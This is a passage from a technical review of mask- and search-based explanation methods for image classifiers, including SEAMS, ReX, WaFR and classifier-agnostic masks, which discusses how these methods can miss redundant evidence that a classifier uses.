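On photographs from the 20-class VOC-2007 dataset, the classifier gave "cat" an average probability of 72.8% for intact pictures of cats and 60.6% when only the region in the cat mask was visible. With the masks for four other classes, the probability of "cat" was about 6%. For pictures of dogs, showing only the region in the dog mask lowered the average probability of "dog" from 58.0% to just 57.6%. These results show that the masks select evidence for the right class and keep most of what the classifier needs, but they don't measure how much evidence lies outside the masks.

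Stalder and colleagues wanted to also mark less important regions that still contributed significantly. They point out that a common score works against this aim. The score, which they adapted from Dabkowski and Gal, is the logarithm of the mask's area minus the logarithm of the classifier's probability, and lower is better. Until the area reaches 5%, halving it lowers the score by 0.69 if the probability stays the same, so leaving out redundant evidence improves the score.

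### SEAMS, a preservation method from 2026

The preservation objective is still in use. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced a version called SEAMS. It optimises one mask per photograph and has no masked-out term:

1. Choose an output to preserve and record its value for the intact photograph. It can be the probability of a class or an embedding, a list of numbers with which the network summarises the picture.
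2. Give every pixel a positive number. Divide each number by the average, multiply by a budget α and cap the result at 1. The results form the mask M. With α at its starting value of 0.25, a pixel reaches 1 only if its number is at least four times the average.
3. Build a composite of three images: M⊙x + D⊙(distorted copy) + N⊙(blurred copy), where D = min(1 − M, α) and N = 1 − M − D. The distorted copy is the same photograph after random rotation, swirling, recolouring and cutting.
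4. Crop, rotate and recolour the composite slightly at random, then run the network on it.
5. Compute the squared difference from the recorded output and add 2α. Adjust the pixel numbers and α to lower the total, and repeat for 2,000 steps.

Because the program adjusts α along with the mask, nobody has to set the area in advance, but the penalty still determines what evidence the mask can omit. If the original probability is 0.95, a mask that gives 0.85 has a squared error of 0.01. Reducing α by 0.005 offsets this error. Apart from the random changes in step 4, the search therefore favours dropping evidence that accounts for ten percentage points of probability whenever this reduces α by more than 0.5% of the image.

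The masks were correspondingly small. On ten photographs, preserving the class probability took an average budget of 1.7% for ViT-S/16, a transformer that processes a picture as a grid of patches, and 1.2% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. Preserving the embedding, the network's summary of the picture, took 8.6% and 2.8%, respectively. The larger budgets show that a mask can preserve the class probability while removing content that the embedding represents.

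The objectives produced different masks for a photograph of an ice-cream sundae. The transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for "ice cream" marked the white scoop, with a budget of 1.6%, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" marked the drizzle, with a budget of 1.4%. The mask that preserved the embedding covered both, with a budget of 10.5%.

The filler also supplies some of the information. As α shrinks, so does the share of the distorted copy. At α = 0.017, an unmarked pixel is 98.3% blurred original. On the ten photographs, the average class probability was 0.934 with a blurred background and 0.682 with a grey one. For a spaniel, the probability fell from 0.932 to 0.341. Trędowicz and colleagues think the gap measures how much the masks rely on the coarse context that remains after blurring. The grey background may also lower the probability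 for other reasons, but a mask that works only when surrounded by a blurred copy of the scene doesn't contain all the evidence.

The masks were tested with insertion, which reveals pixels from the most to the least important, and deletion, which hides them in that order. Each score is the average probability of the label as pixels are revealed or hidden. Masks optimised to preserve the class probability scored 0.822 on insertion (higher is better) and 0.257 on deletion (lower is better) for ViT-S/16, and 0.775 and 0.258 for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

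Comparisons with other methods show a difference between sufficiency and necessity. The table gives results for ViT-B/16, a larger transformer, with hidden pixels filled in from their surroundings. DAVE and LeGrad are heat-map methods for transformers, and iGOS++ optimises a mask for both preservation and deletion.

| Method | Probability with only the top 10% of pixels kept (higher is better) | Score when the top pixels are removed first (lower is better) |
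|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 26.0 | 23.2 |

Of the ten methods tested, SEAMS was best at keeping the label with few pixels, but three others were better at removing the label. Redundant evidence would produce this pattern, since hiding one sufficient region leaves the others in view. The pattern could also arise because a very sparse mask ranks few pixels, so the order of removal is poorly defined once those are gone.

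Photographs with several objects of the same kind support the first explanation. In 14 such scenes, including a basket of strawberries and a row of monitors, the SEAMS mask covered only one or a few of the objects, while DAVE highlighted them all. Trędowicz and colleagues don't regard this as a limitation, because the method is designed to find the least evidence sufficient for the classification. The result is the same as for the "or" classifier, but on real photographs. If the other strawberries also contributed to the classification, the mask omits some of the evidence the network used.

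### Different networks, different regions

Trędowicz and colleagues also compared masks across networks by dividing the area that two masks share by the area they cover together. For class probabilities, masks from two runs on the same network scored about 0.6, while a mask for ViT-S/16 and one for ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 0.13. If the masks in each pair are equal in size, the two from the same network share about three quarters of their pixels, and the ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny masks share under a quarter.

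They conclude that the two networks rely on substantially different evidence. Repeated runs agree, so the difference between the masks is unlikely to be due to chance, and the networks probably do differ in which region preserves the output with the lowest mask penalty. But a network may also be able to use the region that the other network's mask selects. Two "or" classifiers that both respond to either A or B could get different masks if one recognised A slightly more easily and the other recognised B slightly more easily.

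In a transfer test on 100 photographs, two networks each classified images showing only the top 10% of pixels from their own masks or the other's. With the transformer's masks, the transformer gave the correct label an average probability of 58.8%, and ConvNeXt-Tiny gave it 53.6%. With ConvNeXt-Tiny's masks, ConvNeXt-Tiny gave it 67.7% and the transformer gave it 60.3%. Each network could therefore use much of what the other's mask kept. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a random scattering of 10% of the pixels already gave 43.9% on ConvNeXt-Tiny and 51.6% on the transformer. The filler can reconstruct much of the picture when the visible pixels are spread evenly.

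### One outline for two pieces of evidence

Restricting a mask's shape can exclude evidence even when the loss contains both objectives. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) defines a mask by a single closed outline around a movable centre. The distance from the centre to the outline varies smoothly with direction, so 13 numbers determine the whole mask. A straight line from the centre to any point in the mask must stay inside the outline, so the mask cannot have holes or separate pieces.

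Their loss compares embeddings, rewarding similarity between the intact and masked-in images and penalising similarity between the intact and masked-out ones. The area weight adapts during the search and equals 1/(1 − s), capped at 5, where s is the similarity between the masked-in and intact images. The weight rises from 1 at s = 0 to 5 at s = 0.8 and above, so the pressure to shrink the mask is strongest once the region already preserves most of the embedding.

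Suppose the patches of the "or" classifier lie on opposite sides of the picture, and an outline around both must also enclose background covering a fifth of the picture. With both objectives and λ = 1, the loss is −0.50 for that outline and 0.10 for an outline around A alone. The wide outline therefore has the lower loss, even though it includes background that the classifier ignores. With λ = 5, the losses are 1.10 and 0.50, so the outline shrinks to one patch and leaves out the other. A mask that could mark two separate patches would have a loss of 0.10 at λ = 5, lower than either outline.

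Karimzadeh and colleagues also allow several outlines, with the number chosen by the user beforehand. They show three examples with two outlines and one with four, where the four outlines failed to cover the main objects. On 100 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the single outline put 60.2% of its weight inside the objects people had marked, compared with 51.4% for the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues. This is closer to a test of precision than of coverage, and it measures agreement with human annotations rather than with the evidence the classifier used.

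### Training on every mask size at once

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a network to rank the pixels rather than produce a single mask. Their loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score, so it depends on masks of many sizes.

In principle, the combined loss rewards ranking redundant evidence early. Divide the toy photograph into ten equal patches: A, B and eight of background. For the "or" classifier, ranking A first and B second gives a deletion score of 0.14. Moving B to last place raises it to 0.86, while the insertion score stays at 0.95. For the "and" classifier, the same move lowers the insertion score from 0.86 to 0.14 and leaves the deletion score at 0.05. The combined loss therefore penalises ranking B last in both cases.

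On ViT-B/16, the network scored 0.138 for deletion and 0.611 for insertion, averaged over three fillers. TIS, an older method that removes groups of patches, scored 0.142 and 0.638. Three further optimisation steps on each test photograph improved the new method's scores to 0.122 and 0.649, better than TIS on both measures.

These averages don't measure coverage alone. Schinagl and colleagues note that the loss favours compact maps, because it rewards a steep change in the output after only a few regions. For the two-of-three classifier, a ranking that starts with A and B gets the same scores wherever C appears. The loss also doesn't determine where evidence ends and background begins in the ranking.

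## Searching an image for every region that supports the decision

Each run of an optimiser returns one mask or one ranking, even when several regions would have served equally well. A search can instead test many regions separately and keep every one that passes. For the "A or B" classifier, it finds that A and B are each enough alone. For the two-of-three classifier, it finds {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, which together cover all the evidence.

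A group at Oregon State University began using search after working on mask optimisers. Their 2021 paper, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, describes photographs, including one of a school bus, in which a small region was enough for a confident classification, but confidence stayed high when that region was hidden. The group suspected that the classifier could also use other evidence.

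### A beam search over 49 patches

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. They counted a region as sufficient if the classifier kept at least 90% of its original confidence with everything else black, and if no smaller region inside it reached that level. The grid has about 563 trillion possible regions, so they used a beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of candidates, w, at each step:

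1. Score the 49 patches with an existing heat map, and take the w highest-scoring patches as the first candidates.
2. Extend each candidate by one patch, trying the 15 highest-scoring patches it doesn't already contain.
3. Run the classifier on every extended region and keep the w regions with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat until the regions reach the 90% threshold.

With w = 15, each round takes at most 225 runs of the classifier. The search took about 28 seconds per photograph, versus three for Grad-CAM, a common method that makes a coarse heat map from a network's internal activity. The search can miss sufficient regions because it drops any candidate whose confidence is still low, even if one more patch would have made it sufficient.

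Shitole and colleagues ran the search on VGGNet, a convolutional network from 2014, using the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. For 80% of the photographs, they found a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, about 20% of the area. With Grad-CAM and I-GOS, a mask optimiser, they found one that small for only about half.

### How many regions the searches found

Shitole and colleagues reported an average of 1.87 sufficient regions per photograph when regions could not share patches, and 4.51 when two regions could share one patch.

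The paper's own breakdown doesn't fit these averages. It gives exactly one region for 79% of photographs under the stricter rule and 59% under the looser one, yet the paper lists two and three as the most common counts. The shares for one to five regions imply averages of only about 1.2 and 1.6. The 2021 follow-up supports these lower figures. In its search of 5,000 photographs, about 30% had more than one region when regions could overlap by one patch, close to the breakdown's 31% for two to five regions. The early evidence shows one region in most photographs and more than one in roughly three out of ten. In those photographs, a mask of one sufficient region leaves out another that would also have been enough.

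Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran a similar search on 13 networks with a blurred filler. The average number of regions per photograph ranged from 6.8 to 12.6, depending on the network. These counts include regions that overlap heavily, so they don't contradict the earlier counts. For the network with the most regions, 12.6 regions of 5.5 patches each would fill 69 patches if none overlapped, but the grid has only 49.

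They also removed patches from each sufficient region and counted the smaller parts that kept at least half of the original confidence. The table gives averages per photograph for six of the networks.

| Network | Type | Sufficient regions | Patches in each | Smaller parts that keep half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | convolutional, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
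| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional, with design ideas from transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues call a network disjunctive if any of several small regions gives it high confidence, and compositional if its confidence builds up gradually from many parts. Region size explains some of the difference in the last column, because a region of eight patches has 254 smaller parts and a region of six has only 62. It can't explain all of it, because ConvNeXt-T's regions are barely larger than ResNet50-C2's on average, yet they have nine times as many parts that keep half the confidence. Further experiments pointed to normalisation, the step that rescales signals inside a network, as a factor. Batch normalisation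 made networks less compositional than layer or group normalisation did.

A small sufficient mask can leave out whole alternative regions if the network is disjunctive, while for a compositional network, what the mask includes and omits depends heavily on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off from 80% to 50% of the original confidence raises the number of qualifying parts from 222 to 7,268 for Swin-T and from 54 to 297 for ResNet50.

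### Showing how the patches work together

A list of sufficient regions doesn't show what each patch contributes. Shitole and colleagues drew each region at the top of a graph and placed copies below it, each with one patch removed and labeled with the classifier's confidence. In one example, VGGNet misclassified a fence in a seashore photograph as a shopping cart. Its confidence in "shopping cart" was 52% with the fence alone and over 83% with the fence and its reflection, but the reflection alone was not sufficient. A mask covering both would not show that the reflection only added support.

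They tested the graphs on 60 students, who chose which of two partly hidden photographs the classifier would score higher. Students with the graphs answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly on average. Those with I-GOS or Grad-CAM maps answered 5.4 and 5.3, close to the 5 expected from guessing. Another group saw the sufficient regions without the graph and scored significantly lower than students who had the graph, so the regions alone provided only part of the benefit.

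### Ranking pixels by responsibility

A grid of 49 patches can't outline a small detail. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX, a search program that starts with large parts of the image and divides them further where the classifier responds. ReX needs only the classifier's outputs.

ReX ranks pixels by causal responsibility. The responsibility of a part is 1/k, where k is the number of parts in the smallest sufficient region that needs it. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives an example in which a part that is sufficient by itself has a responsibility of 1, and each part of a smallest sufficient region with five parts has 1/5. For the classifier that recognises a dog from its head, or from its body and tail together, the head scores 1, the body and tail score 1/2 each, and the background scores 0.

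All the evidence in this example has a score above zero, so the ranking is complete in the sense used here. The mask that ReX extracts from the ranking is incomplete, because ReX reveals pixels in order of responsibility and stops as soon as the original label returns, which happens once the head is revealed.

Computing exact responsibilities would take too long, so ReX approximates them. It divides the image into four parts, tests every combination with the other parts hidden, and subdivides the combinations that keep the label. It then repeats the process with other random divisions and combines the results. Because it discards parts with low responsibility during the search, the final ranking can omit weaker evidence.

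*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) used such a ranking to extract several regions from one image. In a photograph that a ResNet50 labelled "tennis racket", two of the regions contained part of the racket, and each gave the label a confidence of about 0.23. A third contained part of the player's shorts and gave 0.25. The classifier's use of the shorts may be a flaw, and a single mask over the racket would not have revealed it.

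This result shows that the shorts can support the label, but not that they raised the confidence while the racket was visible. The test images are also unlike ordinary photographs. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) acknowledge that almost every masked image ReX creates is outside the range of images the classifier learned from.

Chockler and colleagues object to the 90% rule because a region can pass it and still get a different label from the whole image. Suppose the whole photograph gives "racket" a probability of 0.30. A region that gives "racket" 0.28 and "ball" 0.40 passes the rule, even though its label is "ball". Under their own rule, "racket" must remain the most probable class, but a region that gives "racket" only 0.05 would pass if every other class scored lower. The number of sufficient regions therefore depends on which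 rule the search uses.

Whether a decision has more than one explanation also depends on the images. Kelly and colleagues report that multiple explanations did not occur in their brain scans or photographs of skin lesions.

### Adding and removing pixels together

Kelly and Chockler extended ReX to look for regions that are both sufficient and necessary. Their algorithm works on two images at once:

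1. Record the classifier's label and confidence for the original image, and multiply the confidence by a chosen fraction δ to set a minimum.
2. Rank the pixels by responsibility.
3. Start with a blank image and an intact copy of the original.
4. Take the next pixel in the ranking, add it to the blank image and hide it in the copy.
5. Stop when the growing image has the original label with at least the minimum confidence, and the shrinking image has a different label.

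For the "A or B" classifier, moving A into the growing image gives that image the right label, but the shrinking image still contains B and keeps the label. The algorithm therefore continues until it has moved both patches. For the two-of-three classifier, the algorithm stops after moving two patches and omits the third, even though all three have the same responsibility.

After each removal, the network's label for the rest of the image indicates what kind of evidence the removed region contained. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, removing the region changed the label to "guenon", another monkey. Kelly and Chockler conclude that the network relied on the muzzle to refine its classification to "colobus". The network still classified the rest of the picture as a monkey, so the region didn't contain all the evidence that the animal was one.

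A second algorithm adds the "adjustment" pixels that restore the original confidence. If the classifier's confidence on the region is too high, the algorithm lowers it by adding pixels with little or no responsibility. If the confidence is too low, it adds pixels with more responsibility. By default, it stops when the confidence matches the original to four decimal places.

A sufficient and necessary region can still omit pixels that are enough for the label by themselves. In the washbasin photograph, this procedure had to extend the region to 82% of the image. With the region hidden, the network labelled the rest of the photograph "toilet seat", so the region met the necessity condition. But when Kelly and Chockler showed the network only the adjustment pixels, which all lie outside the region, it labelled them "washbasin". The necessity test missed these pixels because the other pixels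 outside the region changed the label to "toilet seat".

### When more of the image changes the label

The washbasin result is possible because image classifiers are not monotonic. In the ladybug photograph, adding ten or twenty pixels (the paper gives both figures) to a sufficient region changed the label to "eft".

A region is therefore sufficient only with a particular filler and with everything else hidden. Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter kind of sufficient region, for which the label must stay the same whichever other pixels are visible. The small ladybug region fails this test. A full check would cover every combination of the remaining pixels, so their algorithm approximates it by testing only images along one path through the ranking.

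Non-monotonic behaviour also makes it hard to confirm that a region contains nothing unnecessary. With a monotonic classifier, a program could remove one pixel at a time, restoring each before removing the next. If every removal changed the label, no smaller region inside the original one would keep the label. For a region of 2,000 pixels, this takes about 2,000 runs of the classifier. With a non-monotonic classifier, removing one pixel might change the label and removing a second might restore it, so the program may have to check all of the roughly 2²⁰⁰⁰ smaller regions.

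Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a region is a minimal sufficient, necessary or complete explanation is co-NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in the class co-NP. For problems in this class, a computer can quickly verify a "no" answer given the right proof, which here could be a smaller region that also works. Unless P equals NP, which is an open question, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the image's size.

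Listing every region is even harder because there can be so many. A classifier that needed any 24 of an image's 49 patches would have about 63 trillion minimal sufficient regions. Chockler and colleagues also prove that finding another explanation is no easier in general than finding the first. The proofs concern the worst case, and approximate search is fast in practice. Kelly and Chockler's search took about six seconds per image on ResNet50 and 16 seconds on Swin-T.

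### What half an image is worth

Kelly and Chockler measured the regions using three networks and three collections of photographs. They also applied their algorithms to rankings from Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered copies of an image.

| Ranking | Average size of a sufficient region | Average size needed to restore the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
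| ReX | 4% | 53% |
| LIME | 14% | 54% |
| Grad-CAM | about 5% on ResNet50, 61% on Swin-T | 59% |

The small sufficient regions show that ReX is good at finding a small amount of evidence that preserves the label. Kelly and Chockler treat small size as a sign of a precise ranking, with few unnecessary pixels. But the size of a region does not measure coverage, since a ranking can put one piece of evidence first and all the redundant evidence last.

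The larger regions are a poor guide to how much of the image the classifier uses, because the search has to match the original confidence to four decimal places. If the original confidence is 0.6000 and a region gives 0.6100, the search must keep adding pixels, although the difference would hardly matter to anyone reading the explanation. When the confidence is too high, as in this example, the search adds the pixels ranked least relevant. The three rankings produce sufficient regions of very different sizes, but their larger regions are similar in size, which suggests that the matching rule strongly influences the result.

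A mask this large also gives little information about where the evidence is. A mask placed at random over 53% of an image would contain 53% of the evidence on average, so a mask of that size can cover most of the evidence while doing little better than chance.

The separate layers are more useful than the combined region because they show which pixels first restore the label, which additional pixels must be removed before it disappears, and which only adjust the confidence. In the washbasin photograph, the missing evidence showed up in the label of the adjustment pixels, not in the size of the combined region.

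### Redundant copies in very large images

Searches over very large images usually work by removal, because testing every combination of small regions would take too many runs. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, developed such a method, WaFR, for images that include microscope slides of up to 5.5 billion pixels. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the image into 16 squares. Replace each square in turn with a coarse version of itself, and record how much the classifier's score changes.
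2. Split a square into four if its change is more than a quarter of the largest change at that level.
3. Repeat with the smaller squares until they reach a set minimum size or the search runs out of its allotted runs.
4. Run the classifier on 127 images with random combinations of regions hidden, and use the results to rank the areas that the search did not examine closely.

On the slides, the method needed a median of only 176 runs because it assumes that a region needs no further division if removing it has little effect. Danese and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for redundant evidence, since hiding one copy barely changes the score and the method then doesn't divide the hidden square further.

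They demonstrated this with artificial scenes in which the target was a small checkerboard on a textured background. The scenes could contain several copies of the target, and the researchers chose the rule that combined them:

- When the output was the average of the copies' scores, the search found at least 95% of the copies in scenes with up to 16.
- When the output was the lowest of the scores, so that every copy mattered, it found 98.8% of the copies in scenes with 16.
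- When any one copy was enough, it found one of two copies in one scene and one of four in another.

The search handled 16 copies under the other rules, so the number of copies was not the obstacle. It probably found one copy under the last rule because its threshold is relative. It always splits the square that changes the score most, however small the change, unless no square changes the score.

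The problem also appeared in eight networks trained to detect the target, and with other removal methods. In scenes with two or four copies of the target, WaFR, the sliding patch, RISE and one other method each found between 29% and 70% of the copies. RISE hides many random regions at once, which helps because a redundant copy affects the output when all the others are hidden. If each copy is hidden half the time, independently of the others, this happens in half of the masked images with two copies but only one in eight with four.

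A common accuracy score can hide these omissions. It measures how often target pixels rank above nearby background pixels, where 1 is perfect. WaFR scored 0.974 with two copies and 0.942 with four. A copy only has to rank slightly above its surroundings for the score to be high, and it can still do so when the search never examined it closely.

Real slides often contain several tumour areas. In one of the study's tests, 41 of the 45 slides did. On those 41, the top 5% of patches in WaFR's ranking reached 52% of the areas on average, compared with 14% to 39% for the other removal methods. The classifier may have used the remaining areas as redundant evidence or ignored them, and the doctors' outlines don't show which.

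Testing each region alone avoids this problem. If any one of four copies is enough for the label, each has a responsibility of 1, and adding more copies would not change that. But the maximum number of runs ReX needs grows in proportion to the number of pixels. With WaFR, doubling an image's width and height adds only one level to the search if the evidence occupies few squares.

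## Training a mask against many classifiers, and combining several masks

The methods described so far use one fixed classifier, and they can miss redundant evidence because hiding one copy of it barely changes the classifier's output. One remedy is to keep retraining the classifier as the mask improves, so that the classifier learns to use whatever the mask leaves visible. A simpler remedy is to make several masks for the same classifier and merge them. Retraining reveals evidence that some classifier could use, whereas the merged masks are all made for the classifier that made the decision.

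### Two identical halves

Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, imagine a dataset in which every image consists of two identical pictures side by side. One classifier, f, uses only the left half, and another, f′, uses only the right half and is just as accurate. A deletion mask for f covers the left half and one for f′ covers the right, although either half is enough to recognise the object. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers are unlikely to divide an image this neatly, but equally good models do differ. A task tends to have many different models that perform equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect (*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, 2025).

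Żołna and colleagues wanted a mask that marks every pixel any classifier could use. They therefore look for the mask m that maximises an average over all possible classifiers:

E_f [S(m, f)]

The score S(m, f) is high when m hides the evidence f relies on without covering too much of the image. In the average, the weight of each classifier is proportional to

p(f) · exp(−L(m, f)),

where p(f) is a starting weight, equal for all classifiers in this example, and L is the classifier's average loss on the masked-out images. Classifiers that can still recognise the masked-out images therefore count the most.

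Suppose the mask covers only the left half. Then f gives the correct class a probability of 0.05, while f′ still gives it 0.95. If the loss L is minus the logarithm of this probability, exp(−L) equals the probability, so f′ gets 95% of the weight. The mask scores badly because it hides none of the evidence f′ uses, and its score can improve only if it also covers the right half.

### Retraining the classifier as the mask improves

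Nobody can compute an average over all possible classifiers. Żołna and colleagues approximate it by training two networks in alternation: a masking network, which produces a mask for any image, and a classifier that has already learned to recognise ImageNet photographs. Each round runs as follows:

1. Hide the regions that the masking network currently marks. Adjust the classifier slightly so that it does better on both these masked-out images and the intact ones.
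2. Save a copy of the classifier, called a checkpoint, in a pool.
3. Draw one checkpoint from the pool. The latest has a 50% chance, and the earlier ones share the other 50% equally.
4. Adjust the masking network slightly so that its masks leave the drawn classifier less certain about the masked-out images.
5. Discard some checkpoints if the pool has grown too large.

The first step forces the masks to cover evidence that a fixed classifier would ignore. Suppose the masks hide the heads of dogs. A fixed classifier that relies on heads would fail on the masked-out images, so the masking network would have no reason to cover anything else. But if the classifier keeps training on these images, it learns to recognise the bodies, and the masking network must then cover them as well. The intact images in the first step stop the classifier from getting worse at ordinary photographs.

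The score in the fourth step is the entropy of the classifier's output on the masked-out image, minus a penalty for the area of the mask. Entropy is highest when every class has the same probability, which Stalder and colleagues also aimed for. In preliminary experiments, the score was the classification loss, which a mask can raise just by shifting the prediction from one dog breed to another. The area penalty applies only when hiding the region has changed the label, so a mask can grow without penalty until then.

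In *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, Wei, Feng and colleagues (2017) had already shown the effect of retraining in separate stages. They trained a classifier, erased the region its heat map marked most strongly in each training image, and retrained the classifier on what remained. In their dog example, the first round found the head and the second found the body. They merged the regions from successive rounds and used them to train another network to outline objects.

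The outlines' average overlap with hand-drawn ones rose from 44.9% after one round to 49.5% after two and 50.9% after three, then fell to 48.8% after four. By then, erasing had removed most of some objects, and the classifier had to recognise them from their surroundings. This was a problem for Wei and colleagues, who wanted to outline objects, but the surroundings were still evidence that a classifier could use.

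González-Gonzalo and colleagues also hid regions repeatedly in retinal photographs, but they never retrained the classifier, so the regions they found in later rounds could affect the decision they were explaining. In the dog example, by contrast, a different classifier found the body, so the first classifier might not use it.

### How much retraining helped

Żołna and colleagues compared their masks with the boxes that people had drawn around objects in ImageNet photographs. They drew the tightest box around the largest connected part of each mask. The localisation error is the percentage of photographs in which the area shared by this box and the human-drawn box is at most half of the area they cover together. The official metric also counts a photograph as an error if the predicted class is wrong.

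| Classifiers used to train the masking network | Localisation error | Official metric |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier only | 53.5 | 62.7 |
| Original and latest | 41.3 | 52.7 |
| Latest only | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Pool with a checkpoint from every 100 rounds | 36.1 | 48.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from retraining the classifier. Keeping a pool of past checkpoints lowered the localisation error by only another 0.4 points. The masking network's design also mattered. It shared most of its weights with the classifier in these experiments, and without sharing, the error with a pool was 46.8.

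The size of the masks may explain part of their success. In each experiment, Żołna and colleagues set the area penalty so that the masks covered about half of each image on average. Large masks suit this test because many ImageNet photographs contain one large object. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) reports a localisation error of 50.9 for marking the whole photograph. This is lower than the 53.5 for masks trained against the original classifier, although the two figures come from different sets of photographs. Size is less likely to explain the gap between 53.5 and 36.1, since both kinds of mask had the same target of about half the image.

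Localisation is also an indirect measure of evidence. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly from the road. A mask that correctly includes the road gets a worse localisation score than one that leaves it out.

A more direct test in the 2018 study used 37 classifiers, of which 20 were ResNet-50 networks trained from different random starting points and 17 were existing networks, mostly of other designs. If the masks covered everything a classifier could use, all 37 should fail on the masked-out images. Most did, but they also failed with the fixed-classifier masks, which were trained against the original classifier alone. Żołna and colleagues then filled the hidden regions with colours from the surrounding pixels (inpainting). Accuracy rose sharply for the fixed-classifier masks but not for the classifier-agnostic ones. This suggests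 that the fixed-classifier masks had largely worked by disrupting the classifiers with their pattern, while leaving useful evidence visible.

The 37 networks had all learned from intact images, so the test could miss evidence that a network would learn to use only if the other evidence were hidden. In a stricter test, Phang and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell further when the ranking came from a masking network trained against a pool of classifiers than from one trained against a fixed classifier.

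### Fixed classifier or pool, with each objective

Phang and colleagues separated the effect of retraining from the effect of the objective. They trained masking networks against a fixed classifier and against a pool of 30 checkpoints, using a masked-in objective, a masked-out objective or both. The masked-in objective was to preserve the correct class. The masked-out objective was to either lower the probability of the correct class or raise the entropy of the classifier's prediction.

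| Objective | Error, fixed | Average mask value, fixed | Error, pool | Average mask value, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-in only | 39.8 | 11.2% | 40.3 | 60.7% |
| Masked-out only, raise entropy | 39.7 | 57.8% | 34.3 | 51.0% |
| Masked-out only, lower probability | 41.2 | 33.6% | 34.0 | 50.8% |
| Masked-in and raise entropy | 35.7 | 35.5% | 33.4 | 47.1% |
| Masked-in and lower probability | 38.0 | 11.6% | 33.8 | 52.1% |

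The pool reduced the localisation error for every objective that included the masked-out image, but not for the masked-in objective alone. Adding the masked-in objective to the entropy objective lowered the error by 4 points with a fixed classifier, but by only 0.9 with a pool. A loss that covers both edited images therefore gives much of the benefit of retraining, even when the classifier is fixed.

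For the best combination, the masks trained against the pool were about a third larger than those trained against a fixed classifier, so the 2.3-point difference is hard to interpret. But for the entropy objective alone, the pool produced smaller masks and an error 5.4 points lower, so a larger area can't explain every gain. Phang and colleagues also selected the settings for each version by its localisation error. The masks are therefore sized to match objects, which may be larger or smaller than the evidence the classifier used.

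### Evidence for some classifier, or for this one

Phang and colleagues warn that a mask trained against a pool may be "inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier". The two-halves example supports this warning. The ideal classifier-agnostic mask covers both halves of the image, but classifier f uses only the left half, so hiding the right half would never change f's output. The mask covers all the evidence f used, but its precision is only 50%.

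A classifier-agnostic mask can also omit evidence. In one of Chockler and colleagues' photographs, part of a tennis player's shorts was enough for the label "tennis racket". If other classifiers ignore the shorts, covering them does little to confuse the average classifier, so a mask trained to do that may leave them out. Mistaken decisions are a particular problem because the evidence that leads a classifier to label a fence as a shopping cart is of little use to a pool of classifiers learning the correct labels. Żołna and colleagues also trained their masking network only on photographs the classifier labelled correctly.

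In another experiment, they trained both networks on 500 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and also tested the masks on the other 500. The localisation error was 39.5 for one group of 50 classes left out of training and 38.7 for a group of 200 classes used in training. The masking network found objects even when the classifier had no correct label for them. This is useful for locating objects, but the mask doesn't depend on which label the classifier chose, so it can't show why the classifier chose it.

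Phang and colleagues found that their masks changed when they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones. But their masking network takes the classifier's internal activity as its input, so randomising the weights would change the masks whether or not they covered the right evidence.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, averaged heat maps from more than 80 existing networks into a consensus map for each image. On photographs of birds, the consensus matched the birds' outlines better than any single network's maps did. On ImageNet, the average similarity between a network's own maps and the consensus (where 1 means an identical pattern) was 0.849 for DenseNet161 and 0.594 for AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. The consensus is therefore a worse guide to AlexNet than to DenseNet161.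 Averaging also plays down evidence that few networks use. If only 4 of 81 networks respond to a watermark, its score in the consensus is about 5% of its score in those four networks' maps.

The two networks that Trędowicz and colleagues compared had masks with little overlap, yet each could use much of what the other's mask kept. Evidence found with other classifiers may therefore matter to the original classifier, so a classifier-agnostic mask can provide candidate regions to test. The test is to run the original classifier on only the region that the classifier-agnostic mask marks and the classifier's own mask leaves out. If the original label returns, the classifier's own mask was incomplete. In the two-halves example, the label wouldn't return for f, so the right half can be dropped. A region that fails this test may still support the decision in combination with other evidence, so it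 should also be tested with parts of the original mask visible.

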